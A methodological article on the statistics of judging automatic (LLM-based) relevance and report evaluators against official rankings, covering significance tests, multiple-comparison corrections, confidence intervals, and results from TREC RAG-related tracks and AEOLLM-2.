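A margin of .005 helps avoid overinterpreting rounding differences, but it cannot replace a significance test. A wider fixed margin would not help much either, because the noise depends on the number of topics and on how close the systems are.

The paper's main conclusion, that DeepSeek V3 performs about as well as GPT-4o, has a further problem. Finding no significant difference does not establish that two evaluators are equally good, because a test with little data can miss real differences. To claim equivalence, researchers have to name in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say .03, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −.03 and .03. With 25 queries, the interval may well be too wide for that.

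### Whether two systems really differ

The tests so far assess evaluators. A Wilcoxon test on two systems' per-topic scores compares the systems, but its result can depend on which evaluator did the scoring. *Autorubric* (2026) uses a paired permutation test to compare two commercial research agents, from Google and OpenAI, on 65 questions. Google's agent led by .073 (p = .003) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by .039 (p = .219) with Gemini 3 Flash.

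Both judges put the same system ahead, and their intervals for its lead, .027 to .117 and −.025 to .097, overlap over most of their length. Only the first lead is significant, but that does not show that the judges disagree, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. The verdict version of Wilcoxon paired accuracy would still count this pair as a disagreement.

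#### Many pairs at once

For n runs, Wilcoxon paired accuracy needs n(n − 1)/2 tests on the official scores, and the verdict version needs the same number on the automatic scores. Otero and colleagues ran two-sided Wilcoxon tests at .05 on every pair of runs in five TREC collections. The 59 runs of 2020 form 1,711 pairs, and if all the runs were equally good, about 86 pairs would still test as significantly different.

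Chance of this kind can matter a great deal when real differences are rare. In the 2011 summarisation task where Rankel and colleagues found five significant differences among 435 pairs of systems, chance alone would produce about 22 on average. All five may have been false alarms, in which case missing them would not be an error in an evaluator.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with .05/K for K tests, the next with .05/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of one or more false alarms across all the tests to at most 5%.

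The number of topics limits how small a Wilcoxon p-value can be. With m topics there are 2ᵐ patterns of signs, so the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵐ, which occurs only if one system wins on every topic. Significance at .05 therefore requires at least six topics (2/64 = .031). RAGTIME has 16 assessed topics, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/65,536 = .0000305. Its 59 runs form 1,711 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to .05/1,711 = .0000292. No pair of RAGTIME runs can therefore be significantly different after correction, even if one run beats the other on all 16 topics. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold, so it can't find a significant difference either.

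| Systems | Pairs | Level after Bonferroni | Fewest topics for any significant pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | .0033 | 10 |
| 13 | 78 | .00064 | 12 |
| 46 | 1,035 | .000048 | 16 |
| 59 | 1,711 | .000029 | 17 |

At these minimum numbers of topics, a difference is significant only if one system wins on every topic, and topics on which the two systems tie do not count towards the minimum. The 46 search runs of the 2025 RAG track have 22 topics, which is enough for some pairs to differ significantly. In a single uncorrected test on 22 topics, the ranks of the losing system's wins can add up to at most 65 out of 253 for the difference to be significant. After correction, the limit is 13.

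When some differences tie, many programs compute the p-value from a normal approximation instead of an exact count. If one run beats another on all five topics, the approximation gives a p-value of .043 instead of the exact .0625, so the difference appears significant even though the exact test cannot reach the .05 level with five topics. For very small p-values, the approximation gives values that are too large, and a program that uses it would need 23 topics instead of 17 to find any significant difference among 59 runs.

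*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the speed of the code they write, compares 78 pairs of models and applies Holm's correction. It uses a bootstrap that resamples whole problems, because solutions to the same problem in different programming languages are related. One of its two competitions has only ten problems, and the paper acknowledges that its tests have little power there. A Wilcoxon test could not have found any significant differences in that competition, because Holm's correction for 78 pairs requires at least 12 problems.

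#### The false discovery rate

A single false alarm among 1,711 verdicts barely changes an accuracy computed from all of them, so controlling the false discovery rate is more suitable here than guarding against even one false alarm. This rate is the expected share of false alarms among the pairs declared different, and researchers usually limit it to 5% with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the K p-values from small to large, find the last position k at which the p-value is no more than k × .05/K, and declare all pairs up to that position different.

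With 59 runs and 16 topics, two pairs in which one run beats the other on every topic are enough for significance, because the threshold for the second-smallest p-value is .0000584. The threshold rises quickly if many pairs differ. For the 500th-smallest p-value it is .0146, which an ordinary strong difference can meet.

Suppose that in the running example the official tests give p = .001 for the eight pairs with the largest gaps, .02 for the next five, and .40 for A–B and C–D. Without a correction, 13 pairs are significant.

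| Correction | Significant pairs | Direction version, X | Direction version, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13/13 | 12/13 = .923 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 13 | 13/13 | 12/13 = .923 |
| Holm | 8 | 8/8 | 7/8 = .875 |

Y's accuracy is lower under Holm's method, although its scores have not changed, because the pairs the method removes are ones Y ordered correctly. Accuracies therefore cannot be compared between papers that use different corrections, or between a paper that uses a correction and one that does not.

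The guarantee of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Tests on pairs of systems share systems and topics, and no general guarantee covers them. A stricter variant holds under any dependence, but its thresholds are about eight times lower for 1,711 tests. The plain procedure is probably adequate for choosing which pairs to include in an accuracy calculation, but Holm's method is safer for claiming that one named system is better than another.

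Both sets of tests must also use the same number of topics. Otero and colleagues at first tested GPT-4's labels on 146 to 618 topics a year and human labels on 43 to 82. With nDCG as the measure, 54% to 94% of the system pairs that did not differ significantly under human labels differed significantly under GPT-4's. When they drew random subsets of GPT-4's topics to match the human number, the range fell to 36% to 67%, so the extra topics had caused a good part of the apparent false alarms. The remaining rate is still far above the 5% that uncorrected tests would produce among equal systems.

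### An interval for paired accuracy

A paired accuracy of .95 is based on hundreds of significance tests, but these only compare systems with one another. They don't test whether the evaluator does better than chance, does better than another evaluator, or would do as well on new data, so the .95 is not itself a significance result.

Han and Kim's results show that an automatic judge's preferences can be statistically significant without matching human preferences. Human votes separated 23 pairs of systems significantly. Claude Haiku 4.5's preferences were significant on all 23 and matched the human direction on 22. GPT-6 Luna's preferences were significant on 14 pairs and matched the human direction on seven, the number expected by chance.

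Treating the pairs as independent trials gives rough 95% intervals of .75 to 1 for X (13 out of 13) and .64 to almost 1 for Y (12 out of 13). So the data do not show that X is better than Y on the direction version, and X's perfect result is compatible with a true error rate of one in four. Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because the 13 pairs come from only six systems and one misjudged system can cause errors in several pairs.

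A bootstrap over topics handles that dependence, but repeating the Wilcoxon tests in every draw adds noise to each comparison, and two equally good systems then come out as significantly different about 17% of the time instead of 5%. The set of established pairs also changes from draw to draw and includes many false ones. Han and Kim avoided this by fixing the 23 pairs once, from the original human votes, and redrawing only the votes and verdicts used to measure agreement on them. They found that conclusions on which two judges from different companies agreed were right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for single-judge conclusions, and the interval for the .098 difference was .052 to .194.

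That method works for the direction version. An ordinary bootstrap distorts the verdict version, which has no fixed set of pairs because every pair counts and the verdicts are the data. Computing the accuracy on many random halves of the topics is a cruder way to see how much it varies, though using fewer topics can raise or lower the accuracy in the verdict version.

To test whether a paired accuracy beats chance, one can shuffle the rows of the automatic table among the systems and recompute the accuracy. The shuffled values also give the right baseline. For example, with the 16 assessed topics and a Bonferroni correction, even a shuffled evaluator would have a verdict accuracy of exactly 1 on the 59 RAGTIME runs.

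## Choosing and reporting a statistic: the TREC Auto-Judge results

A significant lead is useful only if the statistic measures what the user needs, and two reasonable statistics can rank different evaluators first. This happened when Farzi and colleagues tested the same simple evaluators on three TREC 2025 tracks. In one of them, DRAGUN, systems write short reports that help readers judge whether a news article is trustworthy. The official score measures how well a report covers questions that assessors considered important. The evaluators were the baseline without a language model and two language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which graded each report from 0 to 3.

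| Evaluator on DRAGUN | Tau | Rho | Pearson's r | Tau-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | .531 | .677 | .759 | .268 |
| Llama 3.1 | .395 | .529 | .770 | .336 |
| Qwen2.5 | .432 | .579 | .809 | .362 |

The baseline is best on tau and rho and worst on r and tau-AP. Its tau corresponds to about 89 reversed pairs out of 378, against about 107 for Qwen2.5, so it orders a random pair of runs correctly about 77% of the time and Qwen2.5 about 72%. When pairs are sampled as in tau-AP, the baseline is right 63% of the time and Qwen2.5 68%. The baseline's mistakes are therefore concentrated near the top of its own list, while Qwen2.5's are spread more evenly.

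Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, so Qwen2.5's lead on r means that the gaps between its averages follow the sizes of the official gaps more closely. The lead may come only from giving the weakest reports much lower scores, since a few extreme runs can dominate r.

Farzi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The rough formula based on the Fisher transformation gives .32 to .69 for the baseline's tau and .20 to .62 for Qwen2.5's, so the baseline's lead could be due to chance. Both values are well below the best result on these reports. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* describes an evaluator that reaches a tau of .872, or about 24 reversed pairs, but it applies the assessors' question lists, which people have to write first.

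### RAGTIME: high values against a related reference

On RAGTIME, the language-model evaluators used the UMBRELA prompt, which grades relevance. The table compares them with two official measures. Nugget coverage is the share of expected facts that a report contains, and the combined measure also requires citations to support the report's sentences.

| Official measure | Evaluator | Tau | Rho | Pearson's r | Tau-AP |
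|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nugget coverage | No language model | .382 | .526 | .827 | .150 |
| Nugget coverage | Llama 3.1 | .691 | .849 | .935 | .466 |
| Nugget coverage | Qwen2.5 | .673 | .846 | .953 | .439 |
| Combined | Llama 3.1 | .539 | .715 | .843 | .278 |
| Combined | Llama 3.1 with a citation check | .532 | .695 | .958 | .359 |

For nugget coverage, the Llama evaluator's four agreement statistics range from .466 to .935, although all of them compare the same two leaderboards. Its tau of .691 means that about 85% of pairs are in the right order. Rho is higher because most misplaced runs are only a few places off. Tau-AP is lower because it gives more weight to pairs near the top of the ranking, and with that weighting the evaluator orders only 73% of pairs correctly.

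Pearson's r is the highest, mainly because some runs are very weak. In the automatic scores that Lawrie and colleagues published for short reports, the ten Thrace runs have a nugget coverage of .066 or less, while most other runs are between .30 and .50. Separating those ten from the rest is enough for a high r, and the baseline reaches an r of .827 even though it reverses about 530 of the 1,711 pairs of runs.

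Adding a citation check lowered tau and rho slightly but raised r from .843 to .958 and tau-AP from .278 to .359. The University of Amsterdam's report run probably shows why. It covered 37% of the expected facts, but its citations supported only 15% of its sentences, so its combined score was .160. An evaluator that grades only relevance would place such a run much too high. Only a few runs have this problem, so correcting them changes the order of few pairs, but it removes some large score errors and some ranking errors near the top, which tau-AP weights more heavily.

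The official scores here came from Auto-ARGUE, the track's automatic tool, so the Llama evaluator's agreement with them is partly agreement between related models. Lawrie and colleagues found a tau of only .549 between Auto-ARGUE and human assessment for nugget coverage, lower than the Llama evaluator's tau with Auto-ARGUE. If both figures covered the same runs, the evaluator's tau with the human ranking could be anywhere from .24 to .86, because its disagreements with the tool could add to the tool's errors or cancel them.

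But related models do not always agree closely. Farzi and colleagues also ran Auto-ARGUE's citation-checking prompt on Llama 3.1. The resulting scores had a tau of only .465 with Auto-ARGUE's sentence support score, which they attribute to the different Llama version and the different way of combining answers. Rho was .511, unusually close to tau, which suggests that a few runs had very different ranks under the two scores.

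Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, tested other evaluators on the same three tracks. They treated differences in tau below .05 as insignificant and discussed only improvements that held across several correlation measures. The baseline's lead of .099 on DRAGUN would meet the first condition but not the second. Requiring several statistics to agree helps keep the winner from depending on the choice of statistic, but it does little to guard against chance, because all the statistics come from the same two tables and a lucky sample of topics can raise them together.

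### Rag4Reports and AEOLLM-2

The results table of the 2026 Rag4Reports challenge, which also used RAGTIME reports, has 21 entries sorted by tau-gap. These six show how the order changes from column to column.

| Entry | Tau-gap | Tau | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-ARGUE, from the organisers | .470 | .636 | .607 |
| Citation accuracy | .414 | .559 | .168 |
| Retrieval quality | .226 | .469 | .415 |
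| Weighted F1 | .127 | .334 | .573 |
| Rank-ARGUE, version 4 | .099 | .375 | .546 |
| Nugget coverage | .075 | .289 | .599 |

Among the 20 participant entries, citation accuracy ranks first on tau-gap and tau but 18th in the topic column. Nugget coverage ranks first in the topic column and 13th on tau-gap.

Citation accuracy uses a small model to check whether the first document cited for a sentence supports it. How carefully a system cites is probably fairly stable across topics and counts toward its official ranking, so the averages rank the systems well. But the check ignores which facts a report contains, so it gives little information about which topics a system did well on. It would be reasonable to use it for ranking these systems, but not for finding out where a system fails.

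The tau-gap column probably reports Gao and Oard's statistic. Lawrie and colleagues use a tau-gap in the RAGTIME overview and cite Gao and Oard for it, and the same six people organised Rag4Reports. The topic column is probably a Pearson correlation, because the overview gives .607 as the topic-level Pearson correlation between Auto-ARGUE and people on the combined measure, and the challenge table has the same value. The topic values should therefore not be compared in size with the tau values beside them.

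The two teams that reproduce the table describe its reference ranking differently. Dietz and Yang call it semi-automatic, with Auto-ARGUE applying questions that people wrote, while Tran and colleagues call it a human ranking. If Auto-ARGUE had produced the reference, Auto-ARGUE's entry in the table should have a tau near 1. The entry's tau is .636, close to the .622 that Lawrie and colleagues found between Auto-ARGUE and the assessors, so the reference was probably human.

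Tran and colleagues report a tau of .555 for their "attribution" evaluator in one table and .291 in another. Dietz and Yang also report .291, and the two tables differ by no more than .001 on every other entry, so .555 is probably a mistake and should be left out of any comparison.

In AEOLLM-2, the NTCIR task on long research reports, Chen and colleagues found that the team RSLIR ranked first on rho, tau-b and pairwise accuracy for the overall score. Its pairwise accuracy was .7796, against .7775 for the next team, ISLab, a difference of about five pairs out of 2,400. Chen and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

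For readability, one team (SCUNLP) was best on all three statistics, but each had a different runner-up.

| Evaluator on readability | Rho | Tau-b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, a plain model | .471 | .3610 | .617 |
| IITBHU | .460 | .3612 | .554 |
| kucs17 | .397 | .277 | .635 |

The difference in tau-b between the first two is negligible. Ties are a more substantial reason for the differences in the accuracy column. Without ties, a tau of .277 corresponds to an accuracy of .638, almost exactly what kucs17 achieved, so it tied very few reports. IITBHU's tau-b would correspond to .681, but its accuracy was .554 because it tied many reports. Someone who must choose one of two reports could break IITBHU's ties at random and get about half of those pairs right.

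Language models also contributed to some of the human scores in AEOLLM-2. Annotators scored readability from scratch, but for the other three qualities they revised scores that a model had drafted. The evidence that these drafts influenced the annotators is mixed. The best evaluators reached a rho of about .69 on comprehensiveness and insight, compared with .52 on readability, but they reached only .54 on instruction following, which also started from drafts.

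Results from the full TREC 2026 track are not yet available. TREC Auto-Judge moved its submission deadline to 14 October 2026 and will compare the entries with manual assessments after the TREC conference. Its pilot named Kendall's tau as the main measure, and ranking by tau would have put the baseline without a language model first on DRAGUN.

### Matching the statistic to the purpose

In the DRAGUN results, the developer of either leading evaluator could pick two statistics on which that evaluator wins. The safest protection against such selective reporting is to decide what the evaluator is for, and which statistic fits that purpose, before computing any of them.

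| Purpose | Main statistic | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out weak systems | Spearman's rho | Tau, and a list of the runs that moved furthest |
| Picking the best system | Tau-AP | Tau, and the official rank of the evaluator's first choice |
| Replacing official judgments | Tau, compared with the noise ceiling | Direction version of Wilcoxon paired accuracy |
| Publishing a difference between two systems | Verdict version of Wilcoxon paired accuracy | Precision and recall of the significant differences |

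When a developer uses an evaluator to discard weak systems, the serious mistake is ranking a good system near the bottom. Rho suits this purpose because it gives large differences in rank much more weight than small ones. Weak runs in the test set are also less of a problem here than in other uses, since the evaluator's task is to recognise them. A program that needs little compute may be good enough, as the baseline's r of .827 on RAGTIME suggests, but the report must also list the systems with large differences in rank, because discarding one good system can matter more than the coefficient.

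Tau-AP, with positions from the automatic ranking, is the statistic to use for picking the best system. Tau should be reported for the same runs as well, since a top-weighted statistic and plain tau can give very different impressions. Wizwand's *Report Generation Evaluation on RAGTIME*, a page that collects published results, lists figures from Li and colleagues for evaluators that match facts to reports. Replacing human-written facts with automatically generated ones lowered tau from .578 to .505 and weighted tau from .589 to .383. A reader who saw only tau would think the automatic facts lowered agreement only slightly.

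When automatic judgments replace the official ones, the leaderboard depends on them entirely, so the order of every pair of systems matters and tau is the natural choice. The direction version of Wilcoxon paired accuracy shows whether the disagreements include differences that the official scores established. The evaluator will also have to score systems that nobody has judged. Agichtein and colleagues tested this by leaving out one group's runs at a time, then measuring how much the scores of those runs changed and how well the ranking still agreed with NIST's.

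A researcher who wants to publish that one system beats another needs to be able to trust the evaluator's significance tests. None of the four statistics in Farzi and colleagues' table measures that trustworthiness, because all four use run averages. The verdict version does, provided the reader also sees the score of a program that never finds a difference. Of the two companion figures, precision is closer to the risk of a false claim.

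### What to report

A reader can check or repeat a comparison if the report covers the following points.

- **The reference.** Say who or what produced the official scores, and name the model if there was one. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one evaluator with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. Its scores correlated at .43 to .61 with three experts and at .03 to .07 with five crowdworkers, although both groups' combined ratings were reliable. "Agreement with humans" is therefore incomplete without the group. The 2025 RAG track has three versions of its answer scores, from fully automatic to largely manual, so the name of the measure alone does not identify the reference.
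- **The official measure.** One evaluator in *Too Many Questions* had a tau of .70 with RAGTIME's nugget coverage and −.01 with its citation support.
- **The systems.** Give the number of runs and teams, the runs left out and the reason, and the range of official scores.
- **The topics.** Give the number, and say whether both tables cover the same ones and whether the statistic uses run averages or single topics. Farzi and colleagues averaged over all topics and Dietz and colleagues only over assessed ones, so small differences between their taus mean little.
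- **The tie rule.** Name tau-a, tau-b or another version, and give the share of tied pairs. Chen and colleagues print the formula and say how their accuracy treats ties, which is what made it possible to explain the readability results.
- **The weights.** For any top-weighted statistic, give the formula and say which ranking supplies the positions.
- **The test.** Name it, with its significance level and whether it is one-sided or two-sided. Say which scores it used.
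- **The correction.** Name the method and give the number of pairs that remain significant.
- **The interval.** Say whether the bootstrap drew topics, systems or both. When comparing evaluators, give an interval for the difference.
- **The ceiling.** Say how you estimated it, or that no second human ranking exists.

### A report on X, Y and Z

Suppose that assessors and all three evaluators scored systems A to F on the same 100 topics, which is enough to separate 13 of the 15 pairs. A full report might begin like this:

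"We compared evaluators X, Y and Z with human scores for six systems from six teams. Official averages range from .30 to .62. Both tables cover the same 100 topics, with no missing scores, and all correlations use averages over topics. No two systems tie, so tau-a and tau-b are equal. Tau-AP uses positions in the automatic ranking. The paired accuracies use two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests at .05 with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which leaves 13 significant official pairs. For the 95% intervals, we resampled the topics behind the official averages and held the systems and the evaluators' averages fixed. The ceiling is the expected agreement between two error-free human rankings, each on its own 100 topics, assuming the score difference between two systems has a standard deviation of .20 across topics."

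| Statistic | X | Y | Z | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | .886 | .886 | 1 | .95 |
| Tau | .733 | .733 | 1 | .89 |
| Interval for tau | .73 to 1 | .60 to .87 | .73 to 1 | |
| Tau-AP | .467 | .787 | 1 | .77 |
| Direction version | 13/13 | 12/13 | 13/13 | above .99 |
| Verdict version | 1 | .933 | .467 | .95 |
| Precision | 13/13 | 12/13 | 5/5 | |
| Recall | 13/13 | 12/13 | 5/13 | |

A program that never finds a difference would score 2/15, or .133, on the verdict version, so even Z is well above that baseline.

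For screening, X and Y are equally good, and neither moves any system more than one place. Z has the best correlations, but its interval is too narrow. Z's scores vary a lot from topic to topic, so its averages would also change on another set of topics, and the interval doesn't account for that.

For picking the best system, Y looks much better than X on tau-AP, but two error-free human rankings would also disagree on both close pairs, as X does, about 18% of the time. Y's tau-AP is slightly above the ceiling even though Y ranks F ahead of E, a mistake that a second human ranking would almost never make. The direction version shows that mistake, so it belongs in the report beside tau-AP.

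X is the best choice for publishing a difference. Z can be used with care, since all five differences it found were real, but its non-significant results are not evidence that two systems are equally good.
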